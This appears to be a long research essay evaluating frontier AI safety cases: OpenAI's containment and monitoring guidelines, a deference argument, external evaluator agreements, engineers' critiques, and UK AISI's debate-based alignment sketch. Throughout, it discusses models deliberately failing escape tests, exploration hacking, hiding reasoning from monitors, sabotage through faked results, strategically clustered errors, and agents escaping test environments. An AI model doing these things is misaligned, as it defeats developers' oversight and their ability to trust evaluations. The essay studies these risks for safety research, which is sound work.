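| OpenAI's guidelines (2026) | List of safeguards for training | Later warning against relying on isolation alone | Aviation-level rigour is an aspiration | Four organisations, from November 2026 |

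Other frontier AI safety cases have adopted diagrams and lists of assumptions more readily than measures of confidence. Anthropic's sketches present a limit on the probability of catastrophe as an ideal. The only detailed calculation for the cyber template uses made-up inputs.

### Following OpenAI's containment premise

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines call on developers to avoid rewarding models for completing tasks in unintended ways, strengthen the isolated environments in which models train, and monitor models closely enough to pause a run before it does harm. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the run. Under the guidelines, the managers responsible for a run should also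 answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

These safeguards would form the lower part of an assurance case, but someone still has to state how safe the run needs to be and explain why the safeguards are enough. Containment is a good premise to examine because OpenAI has described both the claim and some of its support.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI lists the measures behind its claim that a model in training can't reach anything outside its environment. It restricts what each model may do, runs the work on virtual machines that separate it from the underlying computers, and cuts the cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. If they fail, that is evidence that the barriers work against those models.

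To apply this to the model being trained, OpenAI needs a side-claim that the attacking models are at least as good at escaping as the one behind the barrier, and that they used their full ability in the attacks. The first part is harder to maintain during training, because the model may get better at escaping after OpenAI tests it. The September guidelines partly address this by recommending attacks with versions saved during the training run. Frequent tests would narrow the gap, but some training will always happen between tests.

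The second half has weaker support. A model that intended to escape later would have a reason to fail the test deliberately. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block a run. This helps if a model reveals its suspicions, but a model that says nothing might pass unnoticed. The containment premise therefore depends on the claim that the model tried its best to escape, which failed escapes can't establish.

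OpenAI responds by using several layers of protection, so that monitoring can catch what containment misses. The layers add less protection if they fail for the same reason. For instance, a model that hides its reasoning might both underperform in escape tests and evade the monitors. Treating the layers as independent would then lead to too much confidence, as it would with two tests of the code-review model that both omit the same kind of error.

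### Following a deference argument to its first system

Clymer has outlined a deference argument for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Developers start with a system they trust on a limited range of tasks, including building and checking a more capable successor. That successor checks the next one, and so on. Clymer thinks this kind of argument could justify more than 90% confidence that a superintelligent system is safe, or perhaps more than 95% after a couple of years of careful research, but acknowledges that many people would disagree.

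Everything depends on the first system, for which the argument has four premises:

- The system behaved safely on the tasks that people used to evaluate it.
- Safe behaviour on those tasks will carry over to the wider tasks people want to give it, provided that nothing is deliberately misleading the evaluators.
- Nothing is deliberately misleading them.
- The wider tasks include building the next system.

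Developers can support the first premise with test records, and the fourth only defines what they want the system to do. The second needs a scientific account of when a model's behaviour carries over to new tasks, which the outline mentions but does not provide.

Clymer divides the third premise into two claims, that the first system isn't pretending to be well behaved and that nobody else has hijacked it, but supports neither. In GSN, both would carry the hollow diamond that marks an undeveloped claim. They are also the most important claims in the argument, because a system that fooled its evaluators could approve a successor that does the same, and systems in that chain would perform every later check.

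Even if the first system is trustworthy, small errors can build up. With ten handovers and a 1% chance of a mistake at each, the sum-of-doubts bound is 90%, before counting any doubts about the first system. Reaching 95% would require the chance of a mistake at each handover to be at most 0.5%. Clymer doesn't think the argument could provide the assurance people should demand in the near term, which seems right.

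### What outside reviewers can examine

Independent reviewers can look for unsupported premises that a developer has overlooked or would prefer not to find. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Transluce will have about six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and will receive safety case documentation, but it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

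Apollo's assignment looks most like an assurance case. A team of six will spend four months assessing whether a model could work against its developers without anyone noticing. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- People could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

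The list does not show how the four claims depend on each other. If the fourth is false, attempts might have gone undetected, so a record of internal use with no known attempts is poor evidence for the third. The fourth is therefore a side-claim for the third, and Apollo would do well to establish it first. A reader who only counted three well-supported claims out of four would miss this dependence.

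Any conclusion reviewers reach also depends on the access they had. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's findings, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so a safety case that cites those practices would still depend on the company's word that it follows them.

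### Safety engineers' criticisms

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. AI researchers often justify using safety cases by pointing to industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that those industries' record is a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI only if AI researchers also adopt the techniques the industries developed. This reasoning is sound, but the record itself is open to question. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that people generally adopt them because they seem sensible. Habli co-wrote both papers, so their agreement on other points shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

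The main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly asked whether a finished model is safe to release. Engineers in other industries write a safety case throughout a system's life, from design to retirement, and use it to change decisions along the way. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of many earlier engineering decisions, with testing as only one step. An AI developer working this way might change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or managers might reconsider a design before anyone builds it.

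This description fits Clymer and colleagues' framework, though they had said that they were focusing on deployment decisions and that others could adapt the framework to training. It fits *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) less well, since that paper covers decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it. Feakins and colleagues accept that Buhl and colleagues, and later Hilton and colleagues, discussed the whole life of a system, but find both accounts too brief.

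*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added more monitoring before it restored limited access. A safety case that relied only on the original tests would have missed those failures.

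OpenAI has since moved closer to what Feakins and colleagues want. Its September guidelines apply before and during training, though The Indian Express notes that they don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI was describing safety reviews between research, internal deployment and release. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a case by stage, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Such a division needs a side-claim that the whole process is safe if each stage is. The European airspace case lacked the equivalent side-claim for its regions. The claim about stages could be false if, for example, a monitor that works in training has no access to what employees later ask the model to do.

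The second criticism is that AI researchers haven't analysed hazards thoroughly enough. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, in which developers give a model an objective that doesn't match what they want, becomes a hazardous event only when the damage could reach billions. Their own definitions, which use established terms, suggest that it doesn't. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a misspecified goal is a hazard at any scale, and the scale affects how serious the risk is.

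Habli and colleagues criticise the narrow focus for a different reason. A model can help make a weapon only if someone has hostile intentions and the means to carry them out, so an argument about the model's capability already contains claims about society, often unstated. Researchers who focus on catastrophes can reasonably reply that these harms are what make frontier models different from other software. But narrowing the scope is safer if the top claim states it. A case that shows only that a model is unlikely to cause mass deaths shouldn't have "the model is safe" as its top claim. Hilton and colleagues had already listed the choice of top claim as an open problem.

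Feakins and colleagues' third criticism is that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, when an argument should connect the two. The criticism is correct, but Goemans and colleagues had themselves recorded doubts about this branch and called for a more systematic way of handling defeaters.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing about risk cases, which argue that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing one alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, but those were meant to replace safety cases. Risk cases could still be useful as an addition, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend something very similar, the countercase, for finding doubts.

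### The critics' own example

Feakins and colleagues present their own safety argument in GSN. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two example hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they look for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Covering development makes this clearly better than an argument that starts with a finished model. A real case would also need to claim that the list of hazards is complete, since two examples can't establish the top claim.

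They trace the weapons hazard to dangerous information in the training data, which developers can't remove completely because there is so much data. One remedy is to train the model on people's ratings of its answers. Since that is imperfect, developers can also use deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk described as remaining is a greater tendency to flatter users, a side effect of training on ratings, and the person responsible for the risk may then accept it. But the risk that the model will give out weapons information also remains. Because the steps are written down, it is easy to see that the example leaves out whether anyone should accept that risk.

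They also have difficulty with the most extreme risks. They note that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite. They suggest the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer can stop once further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This works for a large but finite harm, but if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any cost, and the developer can never stop. Somebody has to put a limit on the severity or set an acceptable probability, because the principle provides neither.

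### Whether anyone had doubted test isolation

In 2026, AI agents accessed external systems while being tested. One was an unreleased OpenAI model undergoing internal cyber testing, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Any argument that such a test is safe depends on the premise that the test environment is isolated.

The cyber template doesn't include this premise among its three assumptions or eight defeaters. Its top claim is about deployment, so a model could do harm during a test without making that claim false. Buhl and colleagues cover development as well as deployment, but testing could still fall outside both. They define development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, and deployment as releasing it or using it for real tasks.

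It is unclear whether any other published case recorded isolation as doubtful before July 2026. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed why OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone. A reviewer who asked how a cyber test could cause harm would probably have questioned the isolation within minutes, but only if the argument covered the test as well as the release. Events therefore support the criticism about timing more than any other that safety engineers have made.

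### Whether writing a safety case distorts judgement

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing a safety case would harm researchers' reasoning because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He would prefer them to collect evidence about risk, especially since people disagree so much about its size.

Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt has described a badly done safety case, which engineers call "paper safety", where the document exists only to confirm a decision. In a good safety case, they say, people gather evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt recommends. This describes good practice accurately, but Greenblatt is worried about what people will actually do. The Nimrod safety case shows that professional engineers can still produce paper safety after decades of experience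 with the method.

Eliminative argumentation provides a better reply because it asks researchers why a model might be unsafe, instead of asking them to show that it is safe. At BlackBerry QNX, rewording one question brought out a problem that programmers hadn't reported before. That supports Greenblatt's worry about asking researchers to show safety, but it also suggests that changing the question can help.

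Greenblatt also fears that researchers will build tests whose results count only when they are reassuring, so a company might release a model even if a test indicated danger. No diagram can prevent this, but a developer can make it harder by stating in advance which result would stop a release and giving someone else the authority to enforce that commitment. OpenAI's proposed vetoes would partly provide that authority, and they would be stronger if an outsider held one.

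### Expert views on whether safety cases deserve priority

Researchers who have worked on safety cases disagree about how much effort they deserve. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. He says that without safety cases he wouldn't be thinking about failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. For example, one copy of a model might turn hostile and persuade the other copies to join it. His tentative solution is to use a varied group of models that are unlikely to share the same fault.

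Even so, Clymer thinks ordinary research on alignment or control at an AI company would be more useful than safety cases. He thinks companies could write comprehensive safety cases now, but that publishing them takes more effort than it is worth. For the near term he favours risk reports, in which companies disclose the risks they observe without having to persuade anybody that a model is safe. Risk reports are less work and less restrictive, so governments may find them easier to accept.

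Greenblatt also prefers risk reports. He doubts that companies could produce high-assurance safety cases within about four years, because they would need much better security and better ways to deal with scheming models. He is more interested in work that could also provide clear evidence of danger. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, thinks the field pays too much attention to scenarios in which people are willing to accept burdensome precautions. By contrast, an anonymous expert said safety cases should probably be a priority, because a developer that wants to release a potentially unsafe system ought to explain why it is safe enough.

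These views conflict less than they seem to. The anonymous expert is talking about what developers owe the public, while Clymer, Greenblatt and Shlegeris are mainly talking about what a limited number of researchers should work on. Someone could want the law to require safety cases and still advise a young researcher to work on something else. These views also come from only a few people, so they can't show what people in the field generally think.

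Greenblatt predicted that a company probably wouldn't slow down on its own if it couldn't make a high-assurance case. There is now some evidence against this. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But those standards may be well below high assurance, and OpenAI acted after serious incidents, so Greenblatt could still be right about a company that hasn't had such incidents.

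## How a safety case sketch turns missing premises into research problems

UK AISI's alignment team uses safety cases to think more clearly, which is also the main benefit Clymer expects from them. The team writes them for training methods that nobody can rely on yet. According to *Our Research Agenda*, researchers take a proposed alignment method, sketch the argument that would show a model trained with it to be safe, and look for places where the evidence is insufficient. They leave these gaps visible and restate each one as a problem that a specialist can work on.

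One gap in the argument is that a model may behave well in every test but badly in some situation nobody tried. The team restated this as the problem of "eliciting bad contexts", or finding inputs close to the tested ones that make the model misbehave. This gives researchers who study the inner workings of models a smaller goal than understanding a whole network. Meanwhile, other researchers can assume that somebody will solve this problem and work on the rest of the argument.

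UK AISI argues that alignment problems depend on each other in ways that are hard to see, and that researchers therefore tend to choose ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. A safety case sketch is meant to show which problems must be solved for an actual safety argument to work. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the problems by academic discipline, and The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, pays for work on them.

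### A sketch based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest example. It describes a hypothetical, slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours, it sends out a paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks, and the developers reset the data centre. The main worry is sabotage, such as faked results. People can't reliably check work like this, so the developers need another way to train the agent to be honest, which here means giving correct answers.

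In debate training, one AI system answers a question and another tries to show that the answer is wrong. A human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides who won, and the winner gets the reward. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a small part of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces through the function, the critic disputes a single step, and the disagreement comes down to which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

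The hope is that a lying debater will lose at some point like this, so that training rewards honesty. A developer who wanted to rely on it would have to defend four claims:

| Claim | What is missing | Research problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well. | Evidence that it didn't avoid good moves in training | Exploration hacking |
| The game rewards correct answers. | Evidence that false arguments lose and that judges are reliable | Obfuscated arguments; systematic human error |
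| The agent's behaviour holds in deployment. | Evidence that further training keeps up with new tasks | Distribution shift |
| Being right most of the time is enough. | Evidence that the remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | Strategically placed errors |

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They drew the argument in CAE notation, recorded defeaters, and left two evidence boxes blank.

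### What each claim still needs

A model gets better at a game by trying moves and being rewarded for the good ones. If it never tries a strong counterargument, perhaps to keep it hidden from people, training can't reinforce that move. Rewards would stop rising and training would look finished. This is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues claim it is the main way training could settle on the wrong behaviour, but they call this "mostly a hunch", and it is one of the two claims with a blank box.

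The safety case sketch calls for an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model has not passed up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hold up, it probably wasn't neglecting better moves. But this is only convincing if the opponent is trying its hardest, and the opponent may be much the same model, so it could be holding back too. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that specially trained models can resist reinforcement learning and that monitors can detect simple forms of this, but it offers no such guarantee.

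For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an exhaustive process in which debaters explore every argument and counterargument and judges rule on every branch. Nobody could run this process in practice, but debate works if it gives nearly the same answers as the exhaustive process and those answers are true. The first premise could fail because of obfuscated arguments, and the second because of human error. Good judgement about which research to pursue may also be hard to defend step by step, and a debater could use a word in different senses in different branches without the judge of any one branch noticing.

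The third claim relies on continuing the debates and the training after deployment, so that new kinds of task become training tasks too. The developers have to update the model often enough, and the mistakes it makes before each update have to be tolerable. If a single action could do irreparable damage, retraining afterwards would not help. UK AISI therefore wants methods that don't depend on any single output, perhaps by averaging over many.

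The fourth claim has a less obvious gap, which is that a low average error rate does not limit the errors in any single run. Say the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If the errors are scattered at random, a run will contain about ten and practically never 50. But an agent that chose when to err could make 50 bad actions in one run out of five and none in the other four, and still average ten. The developer therefore needs a limit on the worst run as well. Buhl and colleagues do assume that each error is as harmful as possible, and they record the doubt that separate runs might coordinate.

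AISI calls this research problem "unexploitable search". Most requests have many acceptable answers, and a model could choose among them for its own purposes. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) gives the example of a model whose answers all look reasonable but which consistently steers researchers away from one line of work. AISI wants a training method that makes the choice between equally good answers effectively random.

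Besides sabotage, the sketch names malicious code in the agent's output and escape from the data centre as threats. Buhl and colleagues listed escape in May 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment. However, they assumed the data centre was secure enough and didn't develop that branch of the argument.

### Obfuscated arguments: from premise to proof

Researchers have known about obfuscated arguments since 2020. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the claim is false, but neither can find the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of these ten subclaims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which to attack.

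In prover-estimator debate, the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The prover's reward grows with the size of the error. If one of the ten ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each subclaim 90%, so the prover can gain very little.

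Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this without vastly more computation than the prover, provided each step has only a few subclaims. Their bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim in a step.

The protocol works only for arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has a chance of at most ε of being wrong:

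P(the final answer changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 studies support the claim, one wrong study reverses the answer and ρ is 50. When every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the inequality becomes the sum-of-doubts bound. This protocol therefore handles a long assurance case badly when every premise is necessary.

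*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The critic can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using suitable weights, and the debate continues from there. With 66 supporting studies, if the main claim is false, a random pick has about a one in four chance of hitting a false subclaim. Over three levels of argument like this, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a lie 95% of the time. Checking every branch would mean examining nearly a million subclaims.

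The new protocol also has stronger guarantees, because it works on each question rather than only on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. For the earlier protocol to guarantee 95% correct answers with ρ at 4 and three levels of argument, arguments must be stable on all but about one question in 25,600, and the prover must be able to answer the subclaims just as dependably. Training must also bring both debaters within about 0.00004 of their best possible reward, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second claim in the sketch therefore depends heavily on the first, because even slight exploration hacking could break the guarantee.

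The premise that false arguments lose is better supported than it was in May 2025, when Buhl and colleagues could only say they were optimistic about an unpublished protocol. Three of the current authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint of the proof. A developer who had relied on that preprint would have marked the evidence box complete too soon.

Much of the remaining doubt is about stability, the other blank box in the sketch. UK AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, if an agent misunderstands the question at the start, the rest of its work is wasted. Both protocols reject unstable arguments, so instability should make them less useful but not less safe. But neither proof shows how many real research questions have stable arguments, and if few do, developers may be tempted to use the agent without the protocol.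 *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a separate theoretical study of how little of a debate a person needs to check, lists tests with actual language models as an open problem.

### Human error: a harder problem than it looked

Both protocols treat human judgement as correct. Buhl and colleagues expected random mistakes to average out during training but worried about systematic ones. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards them. If judges are wrong about 1% of questions, an ordinary debate will rarely end on one of those questions, but a debater who knows the judges' weaknesses may be able to make every debate end on one.

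The sketch relies on systematic error being low enough, but one recorded doubt is that nobody knows how low it must be. AISI restated the problem with the weaker assumption that people are wrong about some small fraction of questions and nobody knows which ones. A good protocol should work out whether that many errors could reverse the answer and, if so, report that it is uncertain.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how wrong verdicts affect learning. In its model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from one verdict at a time. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, the error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels, but debate has no such general guarantee. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems where the best learner makes only d mistakes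 with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

If d = 50 and a judge is wrong in 1% of 10,000 debates, the 100 wrong verdicts could cause the agent to make on the order of 5,000 mistakes, depending on a constant in the proof. These are constructed worst cases, and real training may go far better, but they show that a low error rate among judges doesn't by itself guarantee a low error rate in the agent.

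Lechner and colleagues also criticise earlier theory for assuming that the debaters already know the judge. Training may not be able to find a winning strategy even if one exists. They give examples of problems that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters can't learn at all. This is another difficulty for the sketch's first claim.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the finding in its title on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, judged by humans and weaker AI models. The finding is encouraging about people, though ten topics can't show how large their systematic errors are. It is less encouraging for the sketch, which relies on models to imitate human judges. The premise about human error is no better supported than in 2025, though researchers now have a clearer idea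 of why it is hard to support.

### What the sketch contributed

UK AISI says that writing the sketch clarified the scope of these problems and the assumptions available for solving them, but did not uncover the problems themselves. That seems fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were already working on their protocol when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch around it, and Irving co-wrote both papers, so the protocol can't count as a result of the sketch.

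The link is clearer for exploration hacking. AISI asked researchers to train models that do it deliberately, so that others could test countermeasures. Jang and colleagues did this, and cite the sketch among the reasons exploration hacking matters. Others had described exploration hacking earlier, so somebody might have run the experiment without AISI's request. One member of AISI's team wrote, in reply to a comment, that the exercise had made exploration hacking seem a possibly larger part of the problem than before.

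Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for mostly justifying finished models. The criticism applies less to this sketch, because Buhl and colleagues used it to decide what to develop.

A commenter on AISI's post doubted that debate would work at all, but was glad that thinking about it still led to problems worth solving. Pfau likewise expects the same problems to come up with other methods of supervising AI. This is most plausible for exploration hacking, which could affect any model trained with reinforcement learning, and for distribution shift and strategically placed errors. Work on the stability of debate arguments would probably lose more of its value if another method replaced debate.

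The commenter was less happy with "systematic human error" as a research problem, because with a detailed enough model of people, every error looks systematic and the problem becomes as large as alignment itself. AISI replied that assuming an unknown fraction of wrong answers keeps the problem small enough to suggest specific changes to the protocol. The commenter's worry looks reasonable so far, since results on this problem have been the least reassuring.

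As AISI also says, researchers can work on most of these problems separately, but the solutions still have to work together. Buhl and colleagues point out that an exploration guarantee is much less useful if the rewards are wrong. If the judge has predictable blind spots, a model that explores thoroughly may just get better at finding them.

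## Whether ranked gaps can set alignment research priorities

A safety case can expose more gaps than anyone has time to close, so somebody has to decide where to start. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a way to order the doubts within a single case. Barrett and colleagues would have developers work in three stages:

1. Investigate doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, for instance by challenging a reasoning step.
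2. Investigate doubts that would force the largest changes to the argument or the system if they proved correct, because such changes can make earlier work useless.
3. Score the remaining doubts and take the highest first.

The score is:

(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt is correct. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if developers refuted the doubt. Effort is a rough estimate, from 0 to 1, of the work involved. The team chooses the three weights.

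Barrett and colleagues apply this to their two doubts about taking a model offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. With every weight set to 1 and invented inputs, they get:

| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks may go unnoticed for weeks. | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers may not follow the shutdown protocol. | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

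The doubt about monitoring ranks first, but almost any formula would put it there because it is more probable, has more impact and takes less effort. The example therefore can't show whether this formula is good. Impact hardly affects the result; without it, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues note that their impact figures are about ten times smaller than their probabilities, and recommend a sensitivity analysis before choosing weights.

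The first stage might even reverse the order of the two doubts. Barrett and colleagues classify the doubt about shutdown as a doubt about a side-claim, but decide that neither doubt challenges a reasoning step. Someone who holds reasoning steps to a deductive standard could reasonably disagree, because a step fails without its side-claim. They would then investigate shutdown first, without calculating anything.

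### When a trivial doubt comes first

Suppose the company with the code-review model has two doubts left, and each would take 0.6 units of effort to investigate. It is 90% likely that the scoring program credited a few reports that named the wrong line, but refuting this doubt would raise confidence in the top claim by only 0.01. It is 50% likely that real errors are harder to find than planted ones, and refuting that doubt would raise confidence by 0.4. With equal weights, the scores are:

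- Wrong lines: (0.9 + 0.01) / 0.6 = 1.52
- Harder errors: (0.5 + 0.4) / 0.6 = 1.50

Under the formula, the company would check line numbers first. The formula adds probability to impact, so a high probability can make up for a negligible impact. A 90% likely doubt with no impact would score 1.50 and tie with the doubt about harder errors.

Raising the weight on impact to 1.03 reverses the order in this example, but whatever weight the team picks, some likely but harmless doubt will outrank a less likely one that matters. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team with few resources may want to give effort more weight, but in their formula the effort weight divides every score by the same number, so changing it doesn't affect the order.

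The formula also combines the probability that a doubt is correct with the impact, which is the gain if the doubt is mistaken. When a doubt is certainly correct, that gain can't happen, but it still raises the doubt's score.

A good reason to start with likely doubts is to find a genuine problem quickly. If either doubt would end the project when confirmed, the company saves effort by checking the likelier one first. Its average effort would be 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.66, against 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 in the other order. But that calculation leaves out impact, and a few wrong line numbers wouldn't end the project.

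### What an answer is worth

Expected value of information is a better measure when the aim is to make a good decision. It is the average improvement in a decision from getting an answer before making it. To calculate it for the same two doubts, assume that:

- The company must either adopt the model as it is or do without it.
- Adopting a reliable model gains 1 unit, adopting an unreliable one loses 4, and doing without it gains nothing. The company should therefore adopt it only if confidence is above 0.8.
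- Confidence is now 0.5 and already allows for both doubts.
- An investigation settles a doubt for certain.

Confidence before an investigation has to equal the average of the possible figures afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. With c for current confidence, p for the probability that the doubt is correct and g for the gain from refuting it:

c = (1 − p) × (c + g) + p × (confidence if the doubt is correct)

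This gives the figures in the third column below.

| Doubt | Confidence if mistaken | Confidence if correct | Decision | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lines | 0.51 | 0.499 | Do without the model either way | 0 |
| Harder errors | 0.90 | 0.10 | Adopt only if the doubt is mistaken | 0.25 |

There is a 50% chance that confidence rises to 0.90, in which case adopting the model would gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 units on average. The company should therefore spend up to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units to learn whether real errors are harder to find. It should spend nothing on checking the line numbers, because no result would change its decision. That check would have value only if confidence were already within about one percentage point of the threshold.

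Real investigations often leave some doubt, which makes them less valuable. Confirming a serious fault would be more useful if the company could repair the model. This calculation also counts only the benefit of learning whether a premise is already true, while much alignment research tries to make a premise true, perhaps with a better training method.

Few teams could quantify the loss from a mistaken release. A rougher method is to multiply the chance of refuting a doubt (1 − p) by the gain from refuting it (g), then divide by effort. This gives 0.33 for harder errors and less than 0.002 for wrong lines. For Barrett and colleagues' own pair, it gives 0.033 and 0.013, so monitoring still comes first.

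### From one case to a field

A funder has to compare gaps across many safety cases. The funder can start by listing the premises, then marking which cases need each one and which research agendas address it. The four cases below are simplified versions of real arguments. The three agendas are invented, and their aims are to develop debate protocols, find models that hide their abilities, and build secure environments. "Topic" means an agenda covers the subject. "Evidence" means the agenda would produce the evidence the cases need if it succeeds.

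| Premise | Cyber template | OpenAI's training guidelines | Debate sketch | Deference argument | Debate agenda | Hidden-ability agenda | Security agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model isn't holding back. | Needs | Needs | Needs | Needs | — | Topic | — |
| What holds in tests holds in use. | Needs | Needs | Needs | Needs | Topic | — | — |
| Checks don't fail for the same reason. | — | Needs | Needs | Needs | — | — | — |
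| The model can't get out of its environment. | — | Needs | Needs | — | — | — | Evidence |
| Developers stop the system in time. | Needs | Needs | — | — | — | — | — |

A premise is neglected if several cases need it but no agenda in the table covers it. One example is the premise that checks don't fail for the same reason, which three cases need. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, the debate sketch assumes that separate runs don't coordinate, and a deference argument fails if a system shares the faults of the successor it approves. A project that measured how often different models make the same mistakes might help with all three.

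The table is useful only if "addresses" is defined strictly. An agenda should count as addressing a premise only if it states the premise in the form the case needs, specifies what result would support it, and has people working towards that result. By this standard, the first two premises are the most neglected in the table, because all four cases need them and no agenda would supply the evidence. They would look covered if working on the topic were enough, but Jang and colleagues studied exploration hacking without producing the exploration guarantee that the debate sketch requires.

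The wording of the premises also matters. "The model isn't holding back" means both that the model doesn't fail hacking tests on purpose and that it doesn't avoid good moves during debate training. Evidence that a model isn't doing one of these wouldn't show that it isn't doing the other. Two cases should share a premise only where a single result would support both, even though this lengthens the table and lowers the counts.

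Counting the cases that share a premise can also mislead, because a premise shared by four weak cases can matter less than one that a single nearly complete case depends on. Suppose a project would raise confidence in a premise from 0.5 to 0.9, independently of the other premises. This would add 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to confidence in a case whose other premises have a combined confidence of 0.9, but only 0.04 if their combined confidence is 0.1.

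### A programme that ranks its research

At least one programme outside AI has used a ranking like this to choose research. The US Department of Energy's Spent Fuel and Waste Science and Technology campaign (SFWST) studies how to bury nuclear waste deep underground. Its *Roadmap Overview and Status* (2018) lists planning and prioritising technical work among the purposes of a repository's safety case. The government suspended its Yucca Mountain repository project in 2010, so researchers now develop general safety cases for clay-rich rock, crystalline rock such as granite, and salt.

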